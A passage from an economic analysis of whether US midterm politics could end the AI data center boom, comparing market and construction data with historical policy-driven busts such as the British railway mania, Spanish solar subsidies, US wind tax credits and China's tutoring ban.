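The lack of announced cuts is only moderate evidence that the vote did no harm. The hyperscalers normally publish results in late October and late January, so the election came just after one chance to revise their forecasts and long before the next. They also have little room to change their plans for 2027. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?* that about half of the US data center capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or further along, and that schedules for 2027 are largely fixed. He also found that nine states with about 41% of planned capacity now have a governor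 or governor-elect who backs a pause. But the promised restrictions cover only new approvals, so he expects 2028 to be the vulnerable year. Few companies publish spending forecasts that far ahead.

### Whether investors overreacted

Technology analyst Dan Ives, who insisted that the midterms would not end the build-out, called the sell-offs of March 2020 and April 2025 "golden buying opportunities" and said November 5 was another.

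A rough calculation supports him. The fall on November 5 took about $3 trillion off US shares. If a company is worth 25 times its yearly profits, like the growing company described earlier, that corresponds to a permanent fall of $120 billion a year in profits. In the case where Texas loses half its projects and half of those move to other states, the hyperscalers spend $67 billion less in 2027. Even if half of that would have been suppliers' profit, they would lose about $34 billion, and builders might make up for it later.

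But the same fall would also make sense if investors raised the return they demand from 8% to just under 8.2%. Nobody can show that such a small increase is unreasonable, especially after an election that revealed how unpopular the industry is.

Ives also picked his precedents from sell-offs that ended well. In 2020 and 2025, policymakers stepped in within weeks. After the dot-com bubble burst, the Nasdaq fell 25% in one week of April 2000, then rose by more than a quarter by mid-July, but an investor who bought at the end of that week and held until October 2002 lost two-thirds of their money.

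So far, the S&P 500 has not rebounded as it did in 2025. Four weeks after the close on April 4, 2025, the worst day of that sell-off, the index was up 12%. After the close on November 5, 2026, it rose briefly, then fell well below that day's level, and on December 4 it was still down slightly less than 1%.

In MacroBusiness' *US midterms* (2026), the investment writer Damien Klassen agrees with Ives that the election was not a disaster. He thinks it even removed a risk, because a close result might have led to months of legal challenges or unrest. But he also thinks many AI profits come from shortages and will disappear as supply catches up, so investors may be paying too much for AI shares whatever politicians do. If he is right, the recovery by November 11 was reasonable, and so was some of the later fall.

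Klassen is less convincing about grid connections. He says restrictions on them hardly matter because 80% of projects planned for 2027 and 2028 will supply their own power. But the pause on permits in Texas also covers the gas turbines that such projects would use. Klassen accepts that a sharp, widespread halt to construction would be a serious risk, but he doesn't expect one.

### What a few weeks of prices can prove

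A single extreme day is good evidence that investors changed their minds about something. If the S&P 500 typically moves 1% in a day, a fall of 4.4% is very unlikely to be chance. Over longer periods, though, random daily moves add up. Over 22 trading days, a typical move is

1% × √22 ≈ 4.7%

The S&P 500 fell about 3.6% in the 22 trading days from Election Day to December 4. A drop of that size could easily happen in a month without an election, so it can't show whether the midterms lowered the value of AI companies.

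Comparing two similar assets is more informative, because most other news affects both. According to Palihapitiya, the extra interest investors demand over US government debt rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points in the three months to December 2 for bonds that finance data center projects. For the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, it rose by 0.15 percentage points. A general panic about AI demand should have hurt both groups of bonds, though it would have hurt the project bonds more because the projects are riskier.

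The extra interest on one of the projects, a Texas data center leased to Amazon, rose by about 0.6 percentage points, four times as much as the technology companies' did. Because Amazon pays the rent, the difference of roughly 0.45 points probably reflects worries about the building and its location more than doubts about whether the tenant can pay. Part of the difference may date from September and October, before the vote. For an owner who borrowed 80 of the 100 that a cluster costs, an extra 0.45 points would add 0.36 to annual interest payments, compared with income of 30.

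## Past booms in which a policy decision set off the fall

Investors in December 2026 had only a month of evidence on how the midterms affected AI spending, but older booms left longer records. In three of them, prices fell around the time of an official decision that people then blamed for the fall, and the records show whether construction stopped.

### The American land boom and the Specie Circular

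In the mid-1830s, Americans rushed to buy frontier land from the federal government, and states borrowed to build canals and railroads. The country's money stock rose from $150 million in 1832 to $276 million in 1836, and wholesale prices rose by about half. Historians long blamed President Andrew Jackson for this inflation because he had vetoed a new charter for the Bank of the United States, which had restrained other banks' lending.

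Peter Temin rejected that account in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). As Sylla explains in *Jackson and Biddle Exonerated?*, a review of the book, Temin found that banks held as much coin relative to their notes and deposits in 1836 as in 1832. Banks had expanded because there was more coin in the country, not because they had become more reckless. Americans had been shipping Mexican silver to China to pay for imports. Once the Chinese began buying large amounts of opium from British merchants, they accepted British cotton buyers' promises to pay instead, and the silver stayed in the United States. British investors also bought American bonds and shares, which let the country keep importing more than it exported. The boom therefore depended on foreign money before Jackson did anything to end it.

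From August 1836, Jackson's Specie Circular required buyers of public land to pay in gold or silver (specie) instead of bank notes. Congress had also voted in June to share the federal budget surplus among the states from January 1837, and the government began moving its deposits between banks to prepare.

The panic came nine months later. Cotton prices had dropped by early 1837, merchants began to fail, and in May banks across the country stopped exchanging their notes for coin.

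Construction lasted much longer. Sylla describes research by John Wallis that found frontier states kept borrowing for banks and transport after the panic, because they expected taxes on rising property values to cover the debt. In 1839 the banks selling the states' bonds could not pay the states what they owed them. Without that funding, the states stopped work on their transport projects, about three years after the Specie Circular. Property values collapsed, and nine states eventually defaulted.

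Temin thought the Circular and the surplus payments had moved too little coin to cause the panic. He blamed the Bank of England, which began tightening credit in mid-1836 because its gold reserves were falling. This soon tightened credit in New York and lowered the price of cotton, which ruined merchants and frightened the customers of the banks that had lent to them.

Rousseau (2002), in *Jacksonian Monetary Policy, Specie Flows, and the Panic of 1837*, used government documents and newspapers to track the movement of coin. New York City's banks held $5.9 million in coin in August 1836, $3.8 million in December and $1.5 million just before they suspended payment in May 1837. Rousseau blames the decline on the government's transfers between banks and the extra demand for coin in the West, where people kept buying land despite the Specie Circular.

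Temin was right that the $4.4 million that left New York was small for the country as a whole, at less than 2% of the money stock. But it was three-quarters of the coin in the city's banks, and New York was already the country's financial center, so a policy that moved even this small sum could do a lot of damage.

Rousseau makes a good case that American policy helped cause the panic of 1837, but the case for blaming the Circular for the depression that began in 1839 is much weaker. Congress had dropped the specie requirement in May 1838, and the economy was recovering until the second crisis hit. Temin again points to the Bank of England, which doubled its interest rate between mid-1838 and late 1839, while Wallis blames the states' borrowing.

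### The British railway mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843. Over the next three years, Parliament authorized another 8,000. A few established lines were earning profits of 10% when government bonds paid about 3%, and investors expected the new lines to do as well.

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that there was never going to be enough traffic. The new lines cost about 50% more than planned and took in 30% to 40% less revenue, and running them used up half of that revenue instead of the expected 40%. The promoters' official forecasts had promised profits of about 7% of capital. With revenue 35% below forecast, that becomes

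7% × 0.65 × (0.5 ÷ 0.6) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.5%

so a typical new line would have earned less than a government bond even if the Bank of England had never raised its rate.

Investors also bought their shares in installments. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, explain that subscribers put down 10% and received a tradable certificate. If Parliament approved the line, the company could "call" on them for the rest as it built the railway. Suppose an investor paid £5 toward a £50 share, and people expected the share to be worth £55 once fully paid. Her certificate was worth about £10, because a buyer would still have to pay the other £45. If the expected value fell to £50, a drop of 9%, the certificate lost half its value. If it fell to £40, the certificate was worthless and she could still owe £45.

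The Bank of England raised its interest rate by half a percentage point on October 16, 1845, according to *Railway Mania, the Hungry Forties, and the Commercial Crisis of 1847* (2015), an article from the New York Fed.

Parliament added to the pressure by requiring railway promoters to pay their deposits into the Bank of England in money. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the opposition leader, Lord John Russell, said in January 1846 that these deposits had come to £3 million the year before and might now reach £9 million. He said people feared for the money market. If the deposits were a tenth of the projects' capital, £9 million implied £90 million of construction, nearly seven times what railways had spent in 1845. The rule was not new, but probably few people had planned for payments that large.

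Share prices began to fall before either event. Campbell and Turner's index peaked on August 8, 1845, and stayed near its peak for two months. According to the investment firm Winton (2018), investors were selling shares to meet calls by early October, around the time news of the Irish potato blight arrived. After the rate rise, shares in the Great Western, Britain's largest railway, were down 40% from August.

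The index as a whole was down only 18% by the end of November. It kept falling until April 1850, when it was 66% below its peak, so almost three-quarters of the decline came after the first autumn. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland, which had once reached £120, were worth £20 by late 1849.

A rise of half a percentage point in the interest rate can't explain losses this large. Odlyzko reports that investors considered 5% a normal return on shares. If they had permanently demanded 5.5%, a share with a steady dividend would have lost about 9% of its value. The rate rise was at most a trigger, perhaps by giving nervous shareholders a common signal to sell.

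Railway spending went on rising for two years after share prices peaked, as Odlyzko's figures show.

| Year | Railway spending (£ million) | Miles Parliament authorized | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 91 | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 805 | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
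| 1848 | 33.1 | 371 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | – | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 8 | 6,621 | 1,918 |

The 1847 figure was 7.3% of GDP, about twice the average that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for American data centers from 2025 to 2032. Even in 1850, when share prices were at their lowest, companies spent as much as they had in 1845.

Part of the delay was construction time. Companies usually started work about a year after Parliament approved a line and took several more years to finish it. Partway through, a company had often spent so much that finishing made more sense than stopping. If a line cost 100 to build and would be worth only 50, a company that had already spent 60 was right to spend the remaining 40, although its shareholders would lose half their money.

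Companies abandoned many lines they had not started. Parliament authorized nearly 9,800 miles of line between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between the end of 1843 and the end of 1852.

Spending also continued through the financial panic of autumn 1847, which the New York Fed article traces to harvest failure, a drain of gold from the Bank of England and a sudden fall in food prices. Odlyzko thinks the panic had little effect on railway investment. But his table shows that investment fell by a quarter in 1848, though some of that must have come from companies finishing lines and having fewer new ones to start.

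Historians mostly disagree about why investors were so wrong. Odlyzko believes they ignored clear evidence, including a widely read survey of October 1846 that showed how little traffic there would be. Campbell and Turner found that the investors were not mainly amateurs. Merchants pledged about 31% of the capital in the subscription lists, while women and clergymen, stereotyped as naive investors, pledged 1.2%. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), Campbell concludes that investors forecast dividends well in the short term but not beyond it. In both accounts, share prices fell because profits fell.

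Policy may have done more to raise railway shares than to lower them. *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices* (Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller, 2024) finds that 58.7% of the rise in railway shares between January 1844 and August 1845 came during periods when news arrived about Parliament's pro-business laws. One of these laws began as a plan to cap railway profits and let the state buy companies that earned too much. After the industry protested, the government promised to do neither to new lines for at least 21 years. Shares could have risen in the same periods for other reasons, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But prices that rise because investors expect favorable laws can fall when investors stop expecting them. AI companies that have benefited from tariff exemptions and a president who opposes regulation face the same risk.

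### The genome statement of March 2000

Before March 2000, the Nasdaq biotechnology index rose 81% in two months, according to *Wall Street and the commercial exploitation of the human genome* (2000), an article on the socialist news site WSWS. Some of the most popular companies, such as Celera Genomics and Incyte, hoped to profit from research on human genes. But the government-funded Human Genome Project was decoding the same genes and giving the data away. The index had been falling since March 6.

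On March 14, 2000, President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair declared that raw data on the human genome "should be made freely available to scientists everywhere" (*Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair*). The statement changed no law, and the Wall Street Journal said it "simply codified a longstanding policy" (quoted in California Healthline's *Leaders’ Call for Free Access Jolts Stocks*).

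Investors were frightened anyway, and the biotechnology index fell nearly 13% that day. Celera lost 19% and Incyte 27%, according to Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*. The Nasdaq composite fell 4%. CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000) attributed the sell-off to concern that the government wanted scientists to have free access to companies' own gene research. CBS News reported that the agreement might halt several companies' plans to sell genetic data to drug makers.

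The next day, companies issued press releases saying that free genome data was good for them, and the index regained 3%, as Lisa Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld. In early April, Clinton said that researchers who found a commercial use for the data "ought to be able to get a patent on it". He added that he and Blair had "crashed the market there for a day" and that he "didn't mean to".

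Lewis blames the slide on people misreading the statement. Misreading explains the size of the fall on March 14, but not why the index was still about 10% lower after a day of reassurance. Some shareholders had probably already wanted to sell after such a steep rise, and the statement gave them a reason.

The March 14 announcement can't have ended the dot-com boom, because the Nasdaq composite had peaked on March 10, 2000. The composite lost 39% that year and was 78% below its peak by October 2002. The biotechnology index rose over the course of 2000, then lost more than half its value over the next two years.

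The statement had no visible effect on research spending. Celera had sold about $940 million of new shares in early March, so it could ignore its share price for a while. In June it announced a first draft of the genome together with the public project. Biotechnology companies raised more money in 2000 than in any earlier year.

Investors' doubts about the business of selling genetic data still turned out to be reasonable. By early 2002, Celera was moving from selling data to developing drugs. But the Human Genome Project, which released its data for free, had been under way since 1990 and would have competed with Celera even if Clinton and Blair had said nothing.

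### Where AI is similar and where it differs

The railway figures suggest that the hyperscalers' unchanged plans in December 2026 are weak evidence that the AI boom will last. Four months after railway shares peaked, annual railway spending had yet to more than triple. Even if a policy shock had already doomed the AI boom, spending could look healthy for another year or more.

The delay should be shorter for AI, because data centers take less time to build than railways did and the most expensive part, the chips, comes last. An owner who has paid for everything else should finish only if the income will be worth more than the chips cost. In the five-year cluster described earlier, the chips would cost another 68 and the income is worth 113.7 today, so the value of that income would have to fall by 40% before it made sense to stop. But a company that has already signed binding orders for its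 chips no longer has that choice, much like a railway that had laid most of its track.

Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that managers of established railways also kept expanding, through new routes and mergers, to protect their existing positions. Shareholders did badly, but a railway that did not expand might have lost its customers to a new line nearby. Hyperscalers may face similar pressure, and this kind of competition can keep spending high long after returns have stopped justifying it.

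The biggest difference is who provides the money. Railway subscribers had a legal duty to pay when a company called on them, so companies could go on building while their shares collapsed. The calls also forced shareholders to sell, which pushed prices down further. Amazon and Microsoft mostly spend their own cash and, apart from existing contracts, are free to stop. Investors who bought OpenAI shares in one funding round don't have to buy more in the next.

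CoreWeave is closer to the American states of the 1830s, which depended on new loans and stopped work when they could no longer borrow. New York's experience in 1837 suggests watching for a company that many others rely on, even if it is small compared with the industry. OpenAI is a plausible candidate because it buys computing power from several of the companies building data centers. A company in this position can protect itself as Celera did, by raising money while investors are still enthusiastic.

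Railways also lasted far longer than chips will. Revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 as new lines opened faster than traffic grew, and it did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. The track was still usable by then, but a data center owner who waited 11 years would wear out two sets of five-year chips.

The short life of chips should also make a glut end sooner. Britain was left with too many railways for years after companies stopped building them. If AI companies stopped buying chips, they would lose about a fifth of their computing power a year on average, though less at first because most of the chips are new. Within a few years they would have to start buying again or turn customers away.

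## Past booms in which policy took away the returns

Policy had much more to do with the three busts in this section than with the fall in British railway shares in 1845. Those shares fell around the time of an interest rate rise, but most new lines would have disappointed their owners anyway. Spanish solar plants depended on a price that the government set, and American wind farms depended on a tax credit that kept expiring. Chinese tutoring companies had plenty of paying customers until the government banned them from making a profit.

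### Spanish solar power

Spain guaranteed solar plants a fixed price for their electricity, known as a feed-in tariff. In June 2007, a decree raised the price for medium-sized plants by 82%, to 41.75 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, about four times what consumers paid. The government aimed for a return of about 7% a year, but the best sites earned 10% to 15%, according to *A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014). Panels were getting cheaper, banks sometimes lent the whole cost of a plant, and investors were looking for alternatives to a weakening housing market. Developers also split large plants into clusters of smaller ones to qualify for the higher price.

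The decree allowed the government to set an end date for the guaranteed price, at least a year away, once solar capacity reached 85% of a 371-megawatt target. Capacity passed that level in August 2007, according to the decree's later replacement, published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2008). Officials then kept the old price for any plant registered before September 30, 2008, according to the regulator CNMC. A plant took only six to twelve months to build, so developers rushed to meet the deadline. They installed 1,664 megawatts in July, August and September 2008, more than four times the original target. The central government had not realized how many projects were coming until about April that year, partly because regional offices were slow to pass on their registrations.

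The September 2008 decree cut the price paid to new plants to 32–34 cents and capped new capacity at about 500 megawatts in the first year. Del Río and Mir-Artigues give two sets of installation figures, both from the energy regulator of the time.

| Year | New solar capacity, yearly data (MW) | New solar capacity, monthly data (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 99 | 97 |
| 2007 | 557 | 544 |
| 2008 | 2,758 | 2,708 |
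| 2009 | 77 | 0 |
| 2010 | 296 | 443 |
| 2011 | 408 | 409 |
| 2012 | 103 (estimate) | 160 (to October) |

The figures for 2009 differ because the regulator was still correcting its database, and its running total fell in some months. Del Río and Mir-Artigues elsewhere give a figure of 155 megawatts, while the industry association's president said it was 70, according to Energia.gr's *Spain photovoltaic installations plunge in 09 as rules change*. Installations fell by at least 94% by any of these counts.

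The cap seems a better explanation than the global financial crisis, which worsened in the same month, because developers still wanted to build. In 2009 they applied to install 4,400 megawatts of ground-mounted solar, many times what the cap allowed. In the first round, the government accepted 392 projects and turned away 664 because the quota was full. Italy, which had the same financial crisis but no such cap, doubled its installations from 345 megawatts in 2008 to 712 in 2009.

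Developers built much less than the cap allowed. They had finished most of their projects before the deadline, and the government did not publish the first list of approved new projects until February 2009. Employment in the industry fell from 41,700 in 2008 to 13,900 in 2009. About 85% of the lost jobs were temporary, and many of those would probably have ended after the rush anyway.

### Cuts to plants already built

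The cap could not reduce what Spain owed to existing plants. Solar subsidies rose from €194 million in 2007 to €2.6 billion in 2009, when solar supplied about 2.5% of the country's electricity. The government also held down consumers' electricity prices, so the whole power system's unpaid costs built up as debt, which exceeded €29 billion by the end of 2012.

In late 2010 the government limited how much electricity existing plants could sell at the guaranteed price. An older plant with fixed panels could sell the equivalent of 1,250 hours of full output a year at that price. Newer plants in the sunniest zone were allowed 1,753 hours. If plants there produced roughly that much, an older one lost the guaranteed price on about 29% of its electricity. Two solar investors told del Río and Mir-Artigues that revenues fell by up to 30%, but that only a few developers went bankrupt.

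An example shows how both could be true. A plant that costs 100 and returns 12% a year over 25 years earns about 12.75 a year, ignoring running costs. A 30% cut in that income leaves 8.9 a year, a return of 7.4%, which is close to what the government originally intended. But suppose the owner borrowed 80 of the 100 at 6% over 15 years. She owes the bank 8.2 a year, so the cut reduces what she keeps from 4.5 to 0.7. She can still pay the bank, but her own investment earns almost nothing until the loan is repaid.

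Spain ended support for new plants in January 2012, introduced a 7% tax on power generators' revenue and reduced the guaranteed returns again in 2013. Investors who sued in Spanish courts lost almost every case, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025), in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Foreign investors could also seek compensation from international tribunals under the Energy Charter Treaty.

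By 2024, investors had started 52 of these cases and Spain had won 14, according to Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2024), a reply to members of parliament. Investors who won were often awarded much less than they claimed. Japan's Mitsui claimed €199 million and was awarded €31.5 million, according to the case list kept by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency. In another case, a committee annulled an award of €128 million because an arbitrator appeared biased, and a new tribunal then awarded the same investors €262 million, according to Mealey's *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission* (2025).

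Companies that won arbitration awards against Spain have rarely been paid. In October 2026, they counted 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion, plus more than €595 million in financial and legal costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Sánchez de la Cruz (2026) wrote in *Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España* that the European Commission was investigating the only award Spain had paid. This was presumably the €32 million that Japan's JGC received in June 2025, which Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) describes.

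Spain argues that European Union law overrides the treaty, so investors have looked for Spanish assets to seize abroad. In Belgium they tried to seize the fees that airlines pay to use Spanish airspace (Grace, *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain*, 2026). American courts had ruled against Spain 13 times by October 2026 (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026). But that same month a Belgian court sided with Spain, which recovered €75.7 million (Economía Digital, *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables*, 2026). An award that takes more than a decade to collect comes too late for an owner who has loan payments to make in the meantime.

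### American wind power

Since 1992, the United States has given wind farm owners a tax credit for each kilowatt-hour a farm produces in its first ten years. For most of that time, a farm had to be running before the credit's expiry date to qualify. The first expiry date was June 30, 1999, according to *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, and Congress then renewed the credit for only a year or two at a time.

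Congress let the federal tax credit for wind power lapse in 1999, at the end of 2001 and at the end of 2003. Developers hurried to install turbines before each deadline. In the year before the first one, they planned to install more than 800 megawatts, twice the country's previous record for a calendar year, according to Wind-Works' *The Great Wind Rush of 99*. New capacity fell by an average of 81% in the year after each lapse, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Renewable-Energy Subsidy Could Expire This Year* (2008).

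The table also includes the near-lapse at the end of 2012. The figures for 2001 and 2003 come from FMLink's *2003 near-record year for wind power* (2004), and those for 2002 and 2004 are calculated from the percentage falls.

| Deadline year | New capacity that year (MW) | New capacity the next year (MW) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | – | – | 93% |
| 2001 | 1,696 | about 460 | 73% |
| 2003 | 1,687 | about 390 | 77% |
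| 2012 | about 13,100 | about 1,100 | 92% |

Construction restarted each time Congress renewed the lapsed credit. The third lapse virtually shut down wind farm construction for the first nine months of 2004, according to *Blowing It* (2005), an article in the trade magazine EC&M. President George W. Bush signed an extension that October, and developers installed a record 2,400 megawatts or so in 2005. Congress then kept renewing the credit before it expired, and the industry grew every year until the recession slowed it in 2010, according to EIA's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012). Because construction repeatedly stopped and restarted with the credit, policy is a far more convincing cause here than in the railway mania.

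The fall in 2013 is the strangest because wind farms had a tax credit for almost the whole year, after Congress renewed it in the first days of January. Yet developers installed only 1.6 megawatts in the first quarter and no large turbines in the second, according to the energy research group RMI. They had finished what they could before the old deadline and had few projects ready to follow. By the end of the year, a record amount of wind power was under construction (Breaking Energy's *Desperately seeking stability* (2014)), partly because the new law covered any project that started construction in 2013.

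Much of the decline was therefore a change in timing. Developers added an average of 7,100 megawatts a year over 2012 and 2013, slightly more than the 6,800 they had added in 2011. But turbine factories still had to pay their workers through 2013.

### Clean energy after the 2025 tax law

In July 2025, President Trump signed a tax law that phased out many clean energy credits. On September 30, it ended the credit of up to $7,500 for electric car buyers. Americans bought a record of about 438,000 electric cars in the third quarter, then about 234,000 in the fourth, a fall of 46%.

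Wind and solar developers got more time, because a project qualifies for the credit if it started construction by July 4, 2026 or is running by the end of 2027. Developers planned to add about 43 gigawatts of large solar plants in 2026, up from about 27 in 2025. Data centers' demand for electricity may explain part of that increase, but the deadlines gave developers a strong reason to build early. If solar follows the pattern of wind, additions will fall late in the decade, so strong figures in 2026 don't mean the law did no harm.

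Manufacturers, who have to plan further ahead, reacted sooner. In 2025, companies cancelled more than $20 billion of planned American factories and other clean energy projects. Some might have cancelled anyway because electric car sales were growing more slowly than they expected.

### Chinese technology and tutoring

On November 3, 2020, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company behind the Alipay app, two days before trading was due to begin. The initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) would have been the largest in history, raising more than $34 billion and valuing Ant at over $300 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized China's financial regulators in October.

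The regulators had also just proposed a rule that would reduce Ant's profits. Ant made loans together with banks and kept only about 2% of them on its own books. The draft rule would require it to fund at least 30%, about 15 times as much of its own money for the same lending. Ant bought back some of its shares in 2023 at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than in 2020.

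The tutoring ban of July 2021 was much harsher. Companies that taught school subjects to children had to become non-profits. They could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach those subjects on weekends or holidays. The government said it wanted to relieve pressure on children and reduce costs for parents. On July 23, when the plan leaked, shares in TAL Education fell 71%, Gaotu 63% and New Oriental 54%.

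New Oriental's founder said the company had dismissed 60,000 people in 2021 and lost 80% of its revenue. By February 2022, the number of tutoring centers in China had dropped by 92%, from 124,000 to fewer than 10,000. But New Oriental used its large cash reserves to move into other courses and online shopping. Its revenue in the year to May 2024 was about $4.3 billion, the same as three years earlier, although its shares were still worth less than half their early 2021 price.

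Venture investment took longer to fall. Investment in Chinese startups reached a record of about $130 billion in 2021, as investors moved from consumer apps to chips and other industries that the government favored. By 2024 it had fallen by roughly two-thirds. Venture funding also fell sharply elsewhere as interest rates rose, so the crackdown explains only part of the decline.

### Why official reassurance didn't work quickly

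In March 2022, a committee led by Vice Premier Liu He promised to support the stock market and soon end the campaign against technology companies. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers 30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, rose 22% that day. By late October, the index had fallen below its March low. Pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and higher American interest rates contributed, but investors had also learned how quickly the government could destroy an industry's profits.

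Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a government is heavy-handed and acts against an industry in one year out of five. Otherwise it is restrained and does so in one year out of a hundred. After a single crackdown, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is heavy-handed to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 69%

A year without intervention only slightly lowers the chance that the government is heavy-handed, because even a heavy-handed government leaves the industry alone in four years out of five. The chance is still 54% after three such years, and it takes 14 to get back to 10%. A reassuring speech hardly lowers it, because either kind of government would want to calm the market.

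Chinese investors had less than three years of calm. In January 2023, a senior official said the campaign was largely complete. That December, regulators published draft limits on spending in video games, and Tencent's shares fell 12% and NetEase's fell 25% in a day. The regulators removed the draft a month later, but investors had seen that new restrictions were still possible.

American wind developers recovered faster because investors had less reason to fear losing a subsidy after a project was built. Any wind farm that opened in time received the credit for ten years, and Congress did not take it away from finished wind farms. The Spanish government had cut the income of plants already built, so a new guaranteed price would have been worth less to investors. Spain didn't have another solar boom until 2019, when developers installed about 4,000 megawatts. By then panels were so cheap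 that large plants could make money at market prices.

### How much of the income depended on the state

One way to compare these industries with AI is to ask how much more private customers would have to pay if government support disappeared:

price rise needed = support ÷ what customers pay

In 2008, Spanish solar plants received an average of 38.9 cents of support per kilowatt-hour, when the market price was about 6.4 cents. To replace that support, customers would have had to pay about 600% more than the market price. The American wind credit was worth 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004. A wind farm that sold its electricity for 3.5 cents would have had to raise its price by about 51% to replace the credit.

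AI companies get most of their revenue from private customers, but governments reduce the cost of building data centers. The five-year cluster described earlier costs 100 and earns 30 a year. If servers lost their exemption from the 25% tariff, the cluster's cost would rise by as much as 15.6. Losing a sales tax exemption like the one in Texas would add about 4. The 2025 law that ended the wind credits also lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. For the cluster's chips, that is worth about 3.5 more than spreading the deduction over five years.

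These three kinds of help come to about 23, well above the cluster's gain of 13.7. Without them, the owner would need 32.5 a year to break even. To earn as much as before, the owner would need about 36 a year, which would mean raising prices by 20%. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than that in the summer of 2026. If the server exemption doesn't count as support, because it only spares companies a new tariff, the required rise falls to 7%.

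| Industry | Support as a share of income | Price rise needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish solar, 2008 | 86% | about 600% |
| American wind, 2004 | about 34% | about 51% |
| AI cluster, 2026 | about 17% | about 20% |
| Chinese tutoring, 2021 | almost none | no price would help |

Chinese tutoring companies received almost no government support, yet they lost more of their business than the American wind industry did in a typical subsidy lapse. Parents wanted to pay for tutoring, but the government barred the companies from profiting from it. The amount of support an industry receives is a good guide to its losses when that support ends, but a poor one to its losses from a ban.

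AI companies need permission to use land, connect to power and export to China. A developer can also lose the right to offer a model, as Anthropic briefly did in June 2026.

American AI companies are still much safer from policy shocks than Chinese tutoring companies were. Their permissions come from many governments, and a company that loses one in Texas can often get it in another state. They can also sue, as Anthropic did over its Pentagon designation. The Spanish cases suggest that lawsuits offer less protection than they seem to, because a company can win in court and run out of money before it collects the award.

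Spain's experience also suggests that a boom can create its own opposition. Each new solar plant added to the cost of the subsidies, so the faster the boom grew, the more reason the government had to stop it. Data centers receive less government support, but they can raise their neighbors' electricity bills, so building more of them will probably anger more voters. Developers can reduce this opposition by paying for the power lines and plants they need. Spanish solar investors had no similar option because the subsidy was their income.

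So far, most American limits on data centers apply to new ones. Construction could therefore stop and restart, as it did for wind power, while the owners of existing data centers benefit from the shortage. A policy that reduced the income of finished data centers, as Spain's later cuts did to solar plants, would be a greater threat to investors. A 7% tax on revenue, the rate Spain charged its power generators, would cut the cluster's gain from 13.7 to about 5.7, and a 12% tax would eliminate it. The owner could try to pass the tax on to customers, but any competitors in states without the tax could charge less.

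## Whether governments would rescue the boom

Policy can end the boom only if governments don't rescue it. They could reverse the harmful policy, lend to companies that are short of cash, buy more AI services or prop up share prices. Only reversing the policy would get a blocked data center built.

### The case for a rescue

People who expect a rescue usually cite competition with China first. Chatham House argued in December 2025 that if American AI companies retreated after a bust, Chinese companies with state funding and cheap open-source models would take over much of the world market. Countries that had built Chinese AI into their infrastructure would then find it expensive to switch back. The article assumed that AI models had nearly stopped improving, which turned out to be wrong, but a bust caused by policy could give Chinese companies the same opportunity.

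The American economy also relies on AI spending, which supplied about a third of its growth in early 2026. A president who let the boom collapse might be blamed for a recession.

Many voters would lose money too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned shares. It also cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the scale of 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. If households spent three cents less a year for every dollar they lost, their annual spending would fall by $600 billion, or about 2% of GDP.

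President Trump has already intervened, most recently by helping Jensen Huang return to Nvidia. Some critics saw this as the government's first bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’* (2026). But Trump's help cost no public money, so it is weak evidence on whether he would spend any.

The economic argument for a rescue is strongest when a company is sound but short of cash. The five-year cluster that loses its first year to a permit dispute is an example. Its remaining income is worth 86.5 today, so a lender who is owed 80 should eventually be repaid, even though the owner can't pay this year. A government loan could carry the owner through at little cost to taxpayers. But if rents also fell by a fifth, the income would be worth only 69.2, and a rescue would move a loss of about 11 from the lender to the public. Officials would have to tell these two cases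 apart during a panic.

### What Washington has done so far

The federal government has supported AI in many ways since 2025, but mostly without spending much.

| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Energy Department chooses four federal sites for AI data centers | – |
| August 2025 | The government takes about 10% of the chip maker Intel | $8.9 billion |
| October 2025 | The Energy Department guarantees a loan for power lines owned by the utility AEP | $1.6 billion |
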